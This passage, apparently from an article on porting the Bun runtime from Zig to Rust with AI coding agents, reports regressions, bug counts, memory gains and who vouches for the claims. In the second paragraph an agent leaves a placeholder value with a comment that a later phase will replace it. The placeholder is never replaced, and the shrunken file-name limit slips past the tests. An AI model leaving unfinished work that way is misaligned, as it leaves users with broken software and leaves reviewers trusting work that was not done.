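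### Defects in the port

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but the Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which is removed from release builds. One such check also added a file to the list that Bun uses to reload web pages during development, so reloading worked in debug builds but could fail for users.

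Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had used 64 as a placeholder for a calculated value and left a comment saying that a later phase would replace it. The placeholder was never replaced, so the number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded. The test suite had more than a million checks, but no test was large enough to reveal the problem. A reviewer comparing the old and new values could have caught it.

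Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that are absent from the Rust version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Some of these improvements came from the team's later work on the Rust code, not from the translation itself. The team also ran the parsers on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

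Most of the evidence about the port comes from Sumner, who works for the company that makes the model. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, called the port an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents, but he was judging the process as Sumner described it. Willison also checked Sumner's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the Rust version since 17 June. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, so the port was running on users' computers. As of 19 July, Bun itself had released the new version only in its test channel.
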